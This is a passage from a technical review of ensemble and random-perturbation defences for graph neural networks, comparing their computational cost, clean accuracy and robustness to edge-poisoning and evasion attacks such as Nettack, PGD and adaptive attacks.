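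In *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), running 30,000 random perturbations through a trained GraphSAGE network took about ten times as long as ordinary training and prediction on a small dataset of credit records, and about four times as long on a larger one. Collecting 30,000 votes from one network therefore took about as long as training four to ten networks.

Using a single network has a drawback under poisoning, because all the votes share the same damaged weights. A compromise is to train perhaps ten networks and run each on ten new copies of the graph. This gives 100 votes with about a tenth of the computation needed to train 100 networks, though the votes from any one network still share its weights.

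### Memory

Wei and colleagues' formulas for the memory of a GraphSAGE network and of the ensemble are

$$b\,r^{\,l}\,d+l\,d^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad k\left(b\,r^{\,l}\,\beta d+l\,(\beta d)^2\right)$$

where b is the number of nodes processed together. The first term is the working memory for those nodes and their sampled neighbours, and the second is the weights. At k = 100 and β = 0.5, the terms are 50 and 25 times those of one network. The second figure again assumes that the hidden layers shrink with the input. With the hidden width fixed at 256, the hundred networks for Cora have about 50 million weights, 58 times as many as a single full network. They occupy about 200 megabytes, which is easily manageable.

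These figures apply when all the networks are in memory together. A defender who trains them one after another needs working memory for only one at a time and can keep the finished weights on disk. Training them in parallel takes less time but uses more memory.

The adaptive network of Ioannidis and Giannakis mixes all ten copies in every layer, so it needs all of them at once.

The copies need little space if the defender only deletes edges, because one bit per edge is enough to record which edges survived. A copy of Cora then takes less than a kilobyte. If the defender inserts edges, a copy of PubMed takes about 7.5 megabytes in a common format that stores each edge in both directions, and a hundred copies take about 750 megabytes. The defender can avoid storing the copies by saving the random generator's seed (its starting number) and recreating each copy when needed.

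### Tuning

Choosing the settings can take more computation than training the final ensemble. Ngo and colleagues ran 453,461 training and attack experiments for their benchmark, 354,501 of them (78%) only to choose settings. They tried 2,187 combinations of settings for a plain GCN and 4,374 for the node-silencing network, each on several divisions of the data into training, validation and test nodes.

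An ensemble of k networks requires k trainings for every combination of settings and data split. Comparing five values of p_keep with 100 networks on five data splits therefore takes 2,500 trainings. At the speeds reported in *Talos*, these would take about 26 minutes on Cora and 5.6 hours on Computers.

Testing the settings against poisoning can take even more computation. Metattack produces one poisoned graph, so each setting needs one new ensemble, but Nettack produces a different graph for every target. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets per experiment and retrained the network for each. An ensemble of 100 networks would therefore need 5,000 trainings to test a single value of p_keep, which would take nearly an hour on Cora. Nettack itself also took 20 seconds on Cora and seven minutes on PubMed to make one change for each of the 50 targets.

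Because the networks are independent, the defender can choose the learning rate and layer width on a few copies instead of a full ensemble. The defender also does not need to train a new ensemble for each value of k, since the votes of the first 10 or 30 networks out of 100 show what a smaller ensemble would have predicted.

The second shortcut doesn't work for GEL because adding a network changes the training of the others. Its developers tried every size from two to nine, and trying each size once takes 2 + 3 + … + 9 = 44 network trainings. The silencing probabilities must also be chosen, and five candidate values for each of six networks would give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, too many to try them all.

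### Noise inside a single network

Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid nearly all of these costs. Their method, NoisyGNN, leaves the graph alone and adds random numbers to a hidden layer of one network. For a two-layer GCN with noise after the first layer, the computation is

$$H=\sigma(\hat A\,X\,W^{(1)})+T,\qquad \text{output}=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A\,H\,W^{(2)})$$

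where Â is the normalised matrix of edges, X holds the features and T is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. The network draws new noise at every pass, in training and in prediction. The strength of the noise, β, is a setting chosen on validation data (it has nothing to do with the share of features in GNN-Ensemble). Noise goes only into selected layers, because earlier work had found that noise in every layer can ruin accuracy.

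The paper derives an upper limit on how far an attack of size ε can shift the distribution of the GCN's outputs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\gamma=\frac{2\left(\|W^{(2)}\|\,\|W^{(1)}\|\,\|X\|\,\epsilon\right)^2}{\beta}$$

More noise lowers the limit because it hides the effect of the changed edges, but it also hides some of the genuine signal. A small γ alone does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

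Ennadir and colleagues define robustness as an average over all small changes to the graph and argue that this also covers the worst case. They reverse the inequality, since the average over the worst changes is at least as large as the average over all changes. The formula for γ does not depend on this step, because its proof bounds the effect of each change separately.

The added computation is small. The noise needs one random number per node and hidden unit, so the added computation grows with the number of nodes but not the number of edges. The paper instead describes it as independent of the size of the graph. The table gives training times in seconds from Ennadir and colleagues and from the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues.

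| Defence | Cora, 2024 | PubMed, 2024 | Cora, 2026 | PubMed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyGNN | 1.29 | 2.41 | 0.77 | 2.13 |
| RobustGCN (nodes as probability distributions) | 1.16 | 34.19 | 3.95 | 5.54 |
| GCN-SVD (simplified version of the graph) | 1.39 | 4.60 | – | – |
| GCN-Jaccard (removes edges between dissimilar nodes) | 1.93 | 12.27 | 1.24 | – |
| GNNGuard | 28.52 | 731.26 | 1.91 | 4.39 |

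NoisyGNN was about 300 times faster than GNNGuard on PubMed in the 2024 study but only twice as fast in the 2026 benchmark. The 2024 study trained every network for 300 epochs, while the benchmark stopped training when accuracy on the validation nodes no longer improved. Differences in code and hardware probably explain much of the remaining gap. Ratios between defences can thus change a hundredfold from one study to another, so the comparison based on *Talos* between GNNGuard and an ensemble of 100 GCNs is equally uncertain.

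NoisyGNN's protection is modest. In the 2024 tests with Metattack, it was the most accurate GCN-based defence when 5% of Cora's edges were changed, scoring 81.2% against 78.9% for the next best. When 10% of PubMed's edges were changed, it scored 73.3% against GNNGuard's 84.1%. The paper's table of these results doesn't include an undefended network, so it doesn't show how much the noise contributed.

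Ngo and colleagues measured how often seven attacks succeeded with a single change per target, made after training. The average success rate against NoisyGNN was 23.7% on Cora and 27.0% on Citeseer, compared with 26.7% and 25.4% against an undefended GCN, so the noise made almost no difference. GNNGuard reduced the averages to 7.4% and 3.9%, but took about two and a half times as long to train as NoisyGNN on Cora. None of the attacks was tailored to the defence.

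GNNGuard is therefore the harder baseline for an ensemble to beat on protection for the computation used, at least on graphs where linked nodes tend to be similar. At its 2026 speed, it trains on Cora in about the time that three plain GCNs take in *Talos*. But it can't replace an ensemble on every graph, because it removed all the edges on Chameleon, a graph of web pages where linked nodes tend to differ.

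## Measuring accuracy on the unattacked graph

Most of the time nobody is attacking the graph, so a defence that lowers accuracy on the unattacked graph makes ordinary predictions worse. Most papers on these ensembles instead report a small gain over a single network trained on the unchanged graph. That gain could come from combining many networks, from training each one on a perturbed graph, or from both. Separating the two effects requires also testing an ensemble whose networks are all trained on the unchanged graph.

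### Many networks or altered graphs

Wei and colleagues ran this test for GraphSAGE on Cora and PubMed. They used the standard split with 1,000 test papers, so each paper counts for 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. They report micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every node has exactly one class. A single network scored 78.9% on Cora and 78.1% on PubMed. The table gives the accuracy of an ensemble of 100 networks for different shares of nodes and features per network.

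| Graph | Nodes per network | 10% of features | 30% | 50% | 70% | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | All | 79.2% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Cora | 70% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Cora | 30% | 76.8% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| PubMed | All | 78.2% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| PubMed | 70% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| PubMed | 30% | 76.0% | 77.9% | 77.6% | 76.8% | 77.2% |

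GNN-Ensemble's main setting, which samples 70% of the nodes and half the features, raised accuracy on Cora by 1.6 points. Using 100 networks raised it from 78.9% to 79.7%, and sampling raised it further to 80.5%. On PubMed, training 100 networks on the full data did not improve accuracy, and sampling added 0.4 points.

Only node sampling changes the edges, and it added very little accuracy. With half the features, using 70% of the nodes instead of all of them added one correctly classified paper on each graph. With all the features, it added five on Cora and none on PubMed. Most of the benefit of sampling therefore came from sampling features, which has little to do with protection against edge attacks.

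The rows for 30% of the nodes matter more for a defence, because at that rate a false neighbour is missing from most of the copies that include its target. With all the features, these ensembles scored 0.9 points less on both Cora and PubMed than 100 networks trained on the full graph. Compared with a single network, the loss was 0.1 points on Cora and 0.9 on PubMed. With fewer features per network, the loss on Cora grew to as much as 2.1 points.

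In more recent work, too, extra networks on an unchanged graph added little accuracy. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained ensembles of five networks that differed only in their initial weights, and repeated each experiment ten times. On Citeseer, accuracy rose from 71.0% for one network to 71.1% for five, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.4 points to almost zero. Ensembles of ten showed virtually the same pattern across the datasets. One would expect such a small gain in accuracy when the networks share most of their errors.

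### One network with random edge deletion

If perturbing the graph raised accuracy by itself, a single network trained with DropEdge could get much of the benefit without the extra computation of an ensemble. In 2019, Rong and colleagues reported that DropEdge raised a GCN's accuracy from 86.6% to 87.6% on Cora and from 90.2% to 91.3% on PubMed, but lowered it slightly on Citeseer. They used far more labelled papers than the standard split provides.

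*Aggregation Buffer* repeated the comparison on 12 graphs with a carefully tuned GCN and ten runs per graph. On eight of the graphs, each run used a new random split. DropEdge scored below the plain GCN on ten of the 12 graphs. The difference was at most 0.3 points on nine of those ten, including Cora, where DropEdge scored 83.3% and the plain GCN 83.4%. On the tenth, Squirrel, DropEdge scored 3.3 points lower. Squirrel is a graph of Wikipedia pages where linked pages tend to belong to different classes.

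On citation graphs, mild edge deletion seems to make almost no difference to the accuracy of a well-tuned network. This agrees with GNN-Ensemble, where node sampling had a tiny effect.

### Other base networks and a larger graph

Wei and colleagues also tried their main setting with other base networks and on two larger datasets. PPI consists of protein interactions, and Reddit is a social network graph with 232,965 nodes. Each cell shows the score of a single network, followed by the score of an ensemble of 100.

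| Base network | Cora | PubMed | PPI | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastGCN | 67.4 → 69.2 | 71.8 → 73.5 | did not converge | 93.7 → 95.1 |
| Cluster-GCN | 81.2 → 83.1 | 76.8 → 77.4 | 98.2 → 98.9 | 95.4 → 96.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.9 → 80.5 | 78.1 → 78.5 | 59.8 → 61.4 | 95.3 → 96.5 |
| GraphSAINT | 78.7 → 80.6 | 75.1 → 76.4 | 98.0 → 98.9 | 96.4 → 96.8 |
| GAT | 83.2 → 84.9 | 77.9 → 78.6 | 98.8 → 99.3 | 96.7 → 97.9 |

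The ensemble was more accurate in all 19 comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. This is the strongest evidence that the method does not reduce clean accuracy at this sampling rate, although comparisons within a column are not independent because they share test nodes. Only the GraphSAGE experiments on the two citation graphs included 100 networks trained on the full data, so the cause of the gains is unknown.

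Wei and colleagues' overfitting test on Reddit has the same gap. They trained GraphSAGE on the usual 153,431 nodes and tested it on 55,703, then swapped the two sets to reduce the training data. They also widened the hidden layers from 256 to 2,048 units, which makes overfitting more likely.

| Training nodes | Hidden units | One network, training / test | 100 networks, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
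| 153,431 | 256 | 97.7% / 95.3% | 96.5% / 96.5% |
| 153,431 | 2,048 | 97.9% / 95.4% | 97.8% / 97.0% |
| 55,703 | 256 | 99.9% / 95.0% | 99.9% / 96.6% |
| 55,703 | 2,048 | 100.0% / 95.1% | 100.0% / 97.3% |

The difference between training and test scores shrank in every row. In the first row, half of the reduction came from a worse fit to the training nodes, while in the others nearly all came from better test scores. The widest networks with the least training data gained the most, 2.2 points, which fits the idea that an ensemble averages out overfitting. However, Rong and colleagues reached 96.5% on Reddit with a single GraphSAGE network trained with DropEdge, the same score as an ensemble of 100 networks with 256 hidden units. The two studies used different implementations, so this comparison is only rough.

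### Silencing features in linked networks

The case for perturbation is stronger when the defender sets nodes' features to zero instead of deleting edges. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Ensemble Learning* tested GEL with each of its two main components removed. The last row shows a single network from the earlier paper by Feng and colleagues, which is the closest available equivalent with neither component.

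| Version | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GEL | 86.5% | 76.0% | 84.2% |
| Linked networks, no silencing | 84.6% | 74.7% | 81.1% |
| One network with silencing | 85.4% | 74.8% | 82.9% |
| One network, no silencing | 83.2% | 70.3% | 78.5% |

Adding silencing to the linked networks raised accuracy by 1.9 points on Cora, 1.3 on Citeseer and 3.1 on PubMed. Using several linked networks with silencing instead of one raised it by 1.1 to 1.3 points. This second gain combines the effect of the ensemble with that of GEL's penalty for disagreement, which lets the networks learn from unlabelled nodes. The paper doesn't include an ensemble of independent networks with silencing, which would have shown how much the penalty contributes.

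Feng and colleagues provide better evidence for silencing alone. In their system, silencing raised a single network's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.4% on Cora and from 78.5% to 80.9% on PubMed. These are averages over 100 runs, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.4 points, so chance differences in the initial weights can't explain the gains. All the runs used the same split.

GEL's comparisons with other methods are less trustworthy. The paper states that it ran the baselines under the same settings as GEL, but for five of them, all 15 accuracies equal the mean plus one standard deviation in Feng and colleagues' table. For example, the GEL paper lists GraphSAGE on Cora at 79.7%, while Feng and colleagues report 78.9% ± 0.8. The GEL paper's text gives GEL a 1.1-point advantage over Feng and colleagues' method on Cora, which matches their mean, but its table implies 0.7. The paper gives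 no standard deviations for GEL, so it is unclear whether GEL's figures are averages or come from the upper end of their range.

### Edge dithering without features

Ioannidis and Giannakis report that their adaptive network beat a GCN even when no edges were attacked. They left out the node features of the three citation graphs to isolate the effect of changing edges. The adaptive network took ten copies of the graph as input, with p_keep = 0.9 and p_add = 0, while the GCN took only the given graph. They show the results only in a plot, without numbers or error bars.

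They suggest that the original graphs contain noisy links, which dithering helps to remove. This is possible, but the adaptive network's third layer, its reuse of the original input or its extra penalties could also explain the gain. Giving the same network ten identical copies of the graph would test the noisy-link explanation, but the paper has no such control. They also list 30 labelled papers for PubMed, although the standard split they claim to follow has 60.

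The result is less applicable to ordinary use because the experiment left out the node features. Researchers typically replace missing features with a unique identifier for each node, as Ioannidis and Giannakis did in a separate experiment on proteins. The first layer then needs separate weights for each of Cora's 2,708 nodes, with only 140 labels to train them. Regularisation may help much more here than when the network can use informative words from each paper.

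### How much of the gain could be chance

On a test set of 1,000 papers, a gain of 1.6 points is 16 papers. Suppose the ensemble correctly classifies 38 papers that the single network got wrong, and misclassifies 22 that the single network got right. The standard error of the net gain is then about √(38 + 22) ≈ 8 papers, so the gain is about two standard errors. With the same amount of disagreement, a gain of 8 papers, the part attributed to sampling on Cora, would be only about one standard error.

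Training adds more noise. The standard deviation of 0.8 points that Feng and colleagues report for GraphSAGE on Cora is as large as the gain from using 100 networks on the full data. Wei and colleagues don't report error bars or the number of runs, so their baseline of 78.9% may come from a single run.

Measured accuracy also depends on which papers are in the test set. *Aggregation Buffer* reports that a GCN's accuracy on Cora had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over ten runs with different splits and initial weights. A gain measured on one split might therefore be noticeably different on another.

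Wei and colleagues also picked their main setting because it did best in the results they had already reported. If ten settings had the same true accuracy and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best-scoring one would look about 0.5 points better than it was. The GEL paper uses different settings for different graphs and doesn't state whether they were judged on validation or test nodes.

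A weak baseline can also exaggerate the gains. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) tuned single networks on the same standard split. They varied the depth, width, learning rate and dropout, and optionally added normalisation and skip connections. The table compares their five-run averages with the results of GNN-Ensemble, whose base networks used default settings.

| Network | Cora, one tuned network | Cora, 100 networks | PubMed, one tuned network | PubMed, 100 networks |
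|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 83.9% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| GAT | 84.5% | 84.9% | 80.3% | 78.6% |

One tuned network was more accurate than an ensemble of 100 untuned ones in three of the four cases. An ensemble of tuned networks might do better still, but neither study tested one. The FastGCN baseline was especially weak, scoring 67.4% on Cora compared with 81.4% in Feng and colleagues' table. The ensemble's 1.8-point gain on Cora closes only a small part of that 14-point gap.

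### Why mild perturbation can help and strong perturbation hurts

With 140 labelled papers and 1,433 features, a network can fit its training labels by relying on accidental details, such as one neighbour's vocabulary. Silencing random nodes makes this a bad strategy, because the neighbour is often missing. Feng and colleagues show that, for a simplified network with two classes and one layer of weights, silencing amounts to adding approximately the following penalty to the loss:

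$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}z_i(1-z_i)\sum_j \bar A_{ij}^{\,2}\,(X_jW)^2$$

Here δ is the silencing probability, z_i is the predicted probability for node i, Ā_ij is the weight of node j in node i's summary, and X_jW is node j's contribution before weighting. Because the weights Ā_ij are squared, the penalty is five times as large for one neighbour with weight 1 as for five neighbours with weight 0.2 each. The factor z_i(1 − z_i) makes the penalty largest for nodes whose predicted probability is near 0.5.

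The penalty grows quickly with δ. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is 0.11 when δ = 0.1, 1 when δ = 0.5 and 9 when δ = 0.9. A moderate penalty discourages overfitting, but a very large one outweighs the classification error, and the network loses accuracy because it makes too little use of real information. The formula is an approximation that becomes less exact as δ grows, but the penalty clearly increases with δ.

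Edge deletion involves a similar trade-off. *Aggregation Buffer* splits the loss under DropEdge into the error on the full graph and the change in the prediction when edges are removed. On PubMed, DropEdge reduced the change in the prediction but increased the full-graph error by about as much, which left accuracy unchanged. The paper attributes this to the aggregation step, because neighbourhood summaries change with the edges even if every node's representation stays the same. It therefore trains a GCN normally, freezes its weights, and then uses DropEdge to train a small additional block that corrects the summaries. This raised the accuracy of a single network from 83.4% to 84.8% on Cora and from 86.5% to 87.6% on PubMed.

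If each network trains on one fixed copy of the graph, it can still overfit that copy, so the benefit has to come from combining networks that make different errors. Perturbing the copies makes the errors less alike, but stronger perturbation leaves each network fewer edges and labels to learn from. A 30% sample of Cora's nodes contains about 42 labelled papers, or six per class. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, 80 networks that each received a separate share of Cora-ML's labels together reached only about 40% accuracy, compared with 79% for one network trained on all the labels.

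How much perturbation is too much depends on the base network. In *Bag of Tricks for Training Deeper Graph Neural Networks* (2021), a two-layer GCN trained with both DropEdge and dropout at a rate of 0.5 scored 72.3% on Cora, compared with the usual 81.5%. A simplified GCN without nonlinear layers scored 80.3% with the same combination.

The effect of deleting edges on accuracy also depends on how far information has to travel. At p_keep = 0.9, a route of two edges survives in 81% of copies, but one of ten edges survives in only 35%. *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) found a rank correlation between the deletion rate and a GCN's test accuracy of about +0.4 on tasks where nearby nodes are enough, and between −0.5 and −0.7 on tasks that need distant ones. The paper's explanation is that deletion makes the network overfit to local information. Results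 from citation graphs, where two layers suffice, may therefore be too optimistic for other applications.

### A measuring procedure

A defender can separate the effects on their own graph as follows:

1. Draw at least ten random splits into training, validation and test nodes, with as many labels as the real application will have.
2. On each split, train k networks on the unchanged graph. Record their average individual accuracy, S₀, and the accuracy of their combined prediction, E₀.
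3. Train k networks on perturbed copies and record the same two numbers, S₁ and E₁.
4. Train a single network with DropEdge at the same p_keep, repeat it with several initial weights, and record the average accuracy, D.
5. Tune each of these three designs separately on the validation nodes, with the same number of trials and the same options for dropout. Use the test nodes only once the settings are final.
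6. Compute the differences within each split, then report their mean and standard error over all the splits.

The total change in clean accuracy divides in two useful ways:

$$E_1-S_0=(E_0-S_0)+(E_1-E_0)=(S_1-S_0)+(E_1-S_1)$$

In the first division, E₀ − S₀ is the effect of having many networks and E₁ − E₀ is the effect of perturbing their graphs. Both were 0.8 points for GNN-Ensemble on Cora, though its perturbation also includes feature sampling. In the second division, S₁ − S₀ is the drop in the average network's accuracy from perturbation, and E₁ − S₁ is how much of that drop is recovered by combining the networks. E₁ − D shows whether the ensemble is worth its extra computation compared with a single network trained with DropEdge.

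Taking differences within each split removes the variation caused by some splits being easier than others. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, ten splits give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.7 points, and about 18 splits narrow it to ±0.5. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because random splits of one graph overlap. With k = 100, ten splits need 2,000 trainings for steps 2 and 3, which take about 21 minutes for plain GCNs on Cora at the speed reported in *Talos*.

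The defender should measure clean accuracy with the p_keep and prediction method they will deploy. An equal vote may need a p_keep near 0.4, and good clean accuracy at 0.9 is weak evidence of good accuracy at 0.4. The defender should also report accuracy separately for nodes with few edges. In *Aggregation Buffer*, a GCN on Cora classified 84.7% of the best-connected third of nodes correctly, but only 79.8% of the least-connected third. At p_keep = 0.4, a node with one edge loses it in 60% of the copies, and an average over all test nodes can hide the resulting drop in accuracy.

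## Testing accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack depends as much on the attack as on the defence. An accuracy figure is only useful if it comes with its threat model: when the attacker changes the graph, how many edges they may change, which nodes they target and what they know about the defence. The table gives these details for the three main methods.

| | Edge dithering | GNN-Ensemble | GEL |
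|---|---|---|---|
| Time of attack | Before training | After training | Not stated |
| Attack | Nettack | RL-S2V, PGD, GF-Attack, IG-FGSM | Random insertions |
| Budget | Not stated | 10% of the edges | Up to 200% of the edges |
| Network used to choose the changes | Simplified GCN | Not stated | None |

None of the three papers describes an attack designed against its own defence.

### Edge dithering against Nettack

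Ioannidis and Giannakis attacked 20 to 60 test nodes in each of four graphs with Nettack. They trained a GCN and their adaptive network on the attacked graph, using 30% of the nodes for training, and measured accuracy on the attacked nodes only. The fourth graph, Polblogs, consists of 1,224 linked political blogs in two classes. Each cell shows the GCN's accuracy in percent, followed by the adaptive network's.

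| Graph | 20 nodes | 30 nodes | 40 nodes | 50 nodes | 60 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.0 → 78.0 | 74.7 → 82.0 | 76.0 → 84.0 | 62.4 → 73.6 | 73.7 → 75.0 |
| Citeseer | 60.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 56.0 | 61.5 → 61.5 | 56.4 → 61.2 | 59.0 → 58.7 |
| PubMed | 74.0 → 72.0 | 71.3 → 75.4 | 69.0 → 71.4 | 66.4 → 68.5 | 69.7 → 74.4 |
| Polblogs | 85.0 → 84.0 | 86.0 → 88.0 | 85.0 → 92.0 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 86.9 → 92.0 |

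The adaptive network did better in 14 of the 20 comparisons, equally well in three and worse in three. Its average gain was 3.5 percentage points.

The samples are small, so the gain from 76% to 84% on Cora amounts to about three of the 40 nodes. If the two networks disagreed on eight nodes in a single run, the standard error of the net gain would be √8 ≈ 2.8 nodes, about as large as the gain. The figures must be averages over several runs, since 76% of 40 is not a whole number, but the paper doesn't report how many runs there were or how much their results varied.

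The attack also seems to have been mild. In the edge dithering test, the GCN still classified about three quarters of the Cora targets correctly, whereas Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy to 1% in the original experiments by Zügner and colleagues. In the β-GNN experiments by Aslan and colleagues, a GCN on Cora scored 75.4% after one Nettack change per target and 52.8% after five. The targets may differ between the studies, but the comparison suggests that the attack in the edge dithering test made about one change per node.

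It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from protection against the attack. The adaptive network beat the GCN on unattacked graphs too, and the paper doesn't report either network's accuracy on the same targets before the attack.

### GNN-Ensemble against four evasion attacks

Wei and colleagues let the attacker add or delete up to 10% of the edges (about 543 on Cora) after training. PGD (projected gradient descent) treats each possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers to increase the network's error, and then samples actual changes that fit the budget. RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning to choose the edges. IG-FGSM changes features as well as edges. The table shows accuracy on Cora, with three other defences for comparison.

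| Network | No attack | RL-S2V | PGD | GF-Attack | IG-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GraphSAGE network | 78.9% | 71.2% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 2.5% |
| GCN-SVD | 75.6% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 56.6% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 77.3% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| Pro-GNN | 78.2% | 74.5% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| GNN-Ensemble | 80.5% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 76.1% | 77.5% |

Under the PGD attack, the ensemble's accuracy was 5.3 points higher than the single network's. The ensemble was already 1.6 points ahead without an attack, so the drop in accuracy is a fairer measure. The attack lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for the ensemble and 6.9 points for the single network.

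GCN-Jaccard, which removes edges between dissimilar papers, lost less accuracy than the ensemble under all three edge-only attacks, on both Cora and PubMed. The differences are only 0.4 to 1.3 points and have no error bars, so they do not establish that GCN-Jaccard is more robust. But they do undercut the paper's conclusion that the ensemble is consistently and significantly better than the other defences. On PubMed under PGD, GCN-Jaccard also had slightly higher accuracy, 74.6% against the ensemble's 74.4%.

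In the IG-FGSM column, the undefended network's accuracy of 2.5% is far below the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes, so the attack must have steered it towards wrong answers almost everywhere. The ensemble scored 75 points higher, at 77.5%, but GCN-Jaccard also scored 73.6%, although it defends by removing edges, which can't undo changes to features. Most likely, the attack fitted its changes to the undefended network's weights, and they had little effect on any network with different weights. If so, the column measures how badly the attack transfers to other networks. GCN-SVD's 56.6% is hard to reconcile with preliminary experiments by Mujkanovic and colleagues, in which it gave no considerable protection against feature changes, even from attacks not adapted to the defence.

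The edge-only attacks were weak by later standards. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 79.9% to 59.1% with a nominal budget of 10%. That drop is three times the one PGD caused in the single GraphSAGE network. They counted the budget relative to the test nodes' edges, so their attacker had only about 0.2 changes per test node, compared with 0.54 in the GNN-Ensemble experiment. Part of the difference in accuracy loss may come from GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours'.

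Wei and colleagues argue that an attacker can hardly optimise against all the base networks together, but they did not try it. For soft voting it is straightforward, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_{A}\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j(c\mid A)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_{A}\,p_j(c\mid A)$$

With 100 networks, the attacker needs 100 backward passes per step instead of one, which makes the attack slower but no harder to set up. GNNs trained on the same graph also share most of their errors, so a change that causes errors in some of the networks tends to cause them in others.

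### GEL against random edges

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Ensemble Learning* tested GEL on Cora with randomly inserted edges, comparing it mainly with GRAND, the single node-silencing network by Feng and colleagues that GEL builds on. GEL was slightly less accurate than GRAND when the insertions numbered less than 100% of the original edges, and more accurate above that. At 200%, where each node gains about eight random neighbours on average, accuracy fell by 17.6% for GEL, 26.5% for GRAND, 28.4% for a GAT and 70.8% for a GCN. These are probably relative declines, because a loss of 70.8 percentage points would make the GCN less accurate than guessing.

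GEL's advantage therefore appears only when most of the edges in the graph are random. A real attacker would change far fewer edges and choose them much more carefully. The paper leaves Metattack and other deliberate attacks to future work, so GEL has no published result against an attack that deliberately chooses which edges to change.

### Averaging over the defender's randomness

A randomised defence gives different answers on different runs, which makes it easy to underestimate the attacker. Let r stand for all the defender's random choices, such as the perturbed copies and the initial weights. An attacker who knows the method but not the draw should look for the altered graph that does the most damage on average:

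$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \mathbb E_{r}\big[\ell_{\text{attack}}(f_r(\tilde A,X),y)\big]$$

If the networks predict from new copies with p_keep = 0.4 and the attacker tries every possible false edge on a single random copy, the most harmful edge has a 60% chance of being missing from that copy. It then seems harmless, and the attacker discards it. With ten copies, the chance that all of them lack the edge is 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%. Testing with only one copy would therefore overstate the defence's robustness, because the attacker would often overlook the most harmful edge.

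Using the same random numbers for the graph before and after a change reduces the noise. Each pair of nodes gets a random number u between 0 and 1, and the copy includes the edge if u is below p_keep (for an edge in the given graph) or below p_add (for an absent one). Adding or removing an edge in the given graph then alters the copy only if u for that pair lies between p_add and p_keep. The rest of the copy stays the same, so any difference in the prediction is due to the attacked edge.

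The final measurement needs newly drawn copies. The search keeps the edge changes that did the most damage on the copies it used, and some of that damage is due to chance, so measuring accuracy on those copies would make the attack look stronger than it is.

Randomness in training matters just as much under poisoning. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked Pro-GNN, their changes at first worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. They solved this by preparing several networks with different seeds and picking one at random at each search step. For GRAND, new random silencing at every step made the search too noisy, so they kept the seed fixed while searching.

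### Re-testing defences with adaptive attacks

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven before running any experiments, generally the most cited in each category. They then designed an attack for each one, with full knowledge of the method, the weights and the data. They recommend six steps:

1. Understand how the defence works.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses, for example by transferring changes that fooled a similar network or by trying every single edge change.
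3. Run a gradient-based attack on the defence itself.
4. Replace any component that blocks or distorts the gradient during the search, but test the result on the complete defence.
5. Choose a loss that rewards new misclassifications. The usual cross-entropy loss can waste changes on nodes that are already wrong.
6. Tune the attack's own settings.

The experiments covered evasion and poisoning attacks, on the whole test set and on single nodes, using Cora-ML and Citeseer with five data splits each. For attacks on single nodes, every split had 120 targets, each with one to 25 edges, and the attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. The researchers tuned both the defences and the undefended GCN for robustness, which helped the GCN substantially. Comparing a defence with a GCN at default settings can therefore overstate the defence's benefit.

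To summarise attacks on the whole test set, they measured how far accuracy stays above that of an MLP, which ignores the edges, as the budget b grows:

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here c(b) is the accuracy under the strongest attack found within budget b, a_MLP is the MLP's accuracy, and b₀ is the budget at which the two are equal. Beyond b₀, the defender would do better to ignore the graph and use the MLP. For single targets, the measure is the area under the whole accuracy curve.

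Adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average, compared with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN and transferred to the defences. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN against attacks on the whole test set. Changing 2% of the edges reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%. Finding a first successful attack took about half an hour of work for GCN-Jaccard and three days for GCN-SVD.

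The 49 defences include edge dithering, its 2020 successor and Chen and colleagues' DropCONN, but none of these was among the seven tested. GNN-Ensemble and GEL are not on the list. No adaptive test of any of these five methods appears to have been published since, so their accuracy against an informed attacker is unknown.

Of the defenses Mujkanovic and colleagues tested, GRAND is the most similar to these ensembles. It kept some of its advantage over the GCN, particularly on Citeseer, but less than its original evaluation suggested. This is mildly encouraging for methods that perturb their input during training, though GRAND is a single network and removes features instead of changing edges. GRAND was also hard to attack well, so a less thorough test would have overestimated its robustness. The search found a strong poisoning attack only when it started from changes that had worked against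 Pro-GNN.

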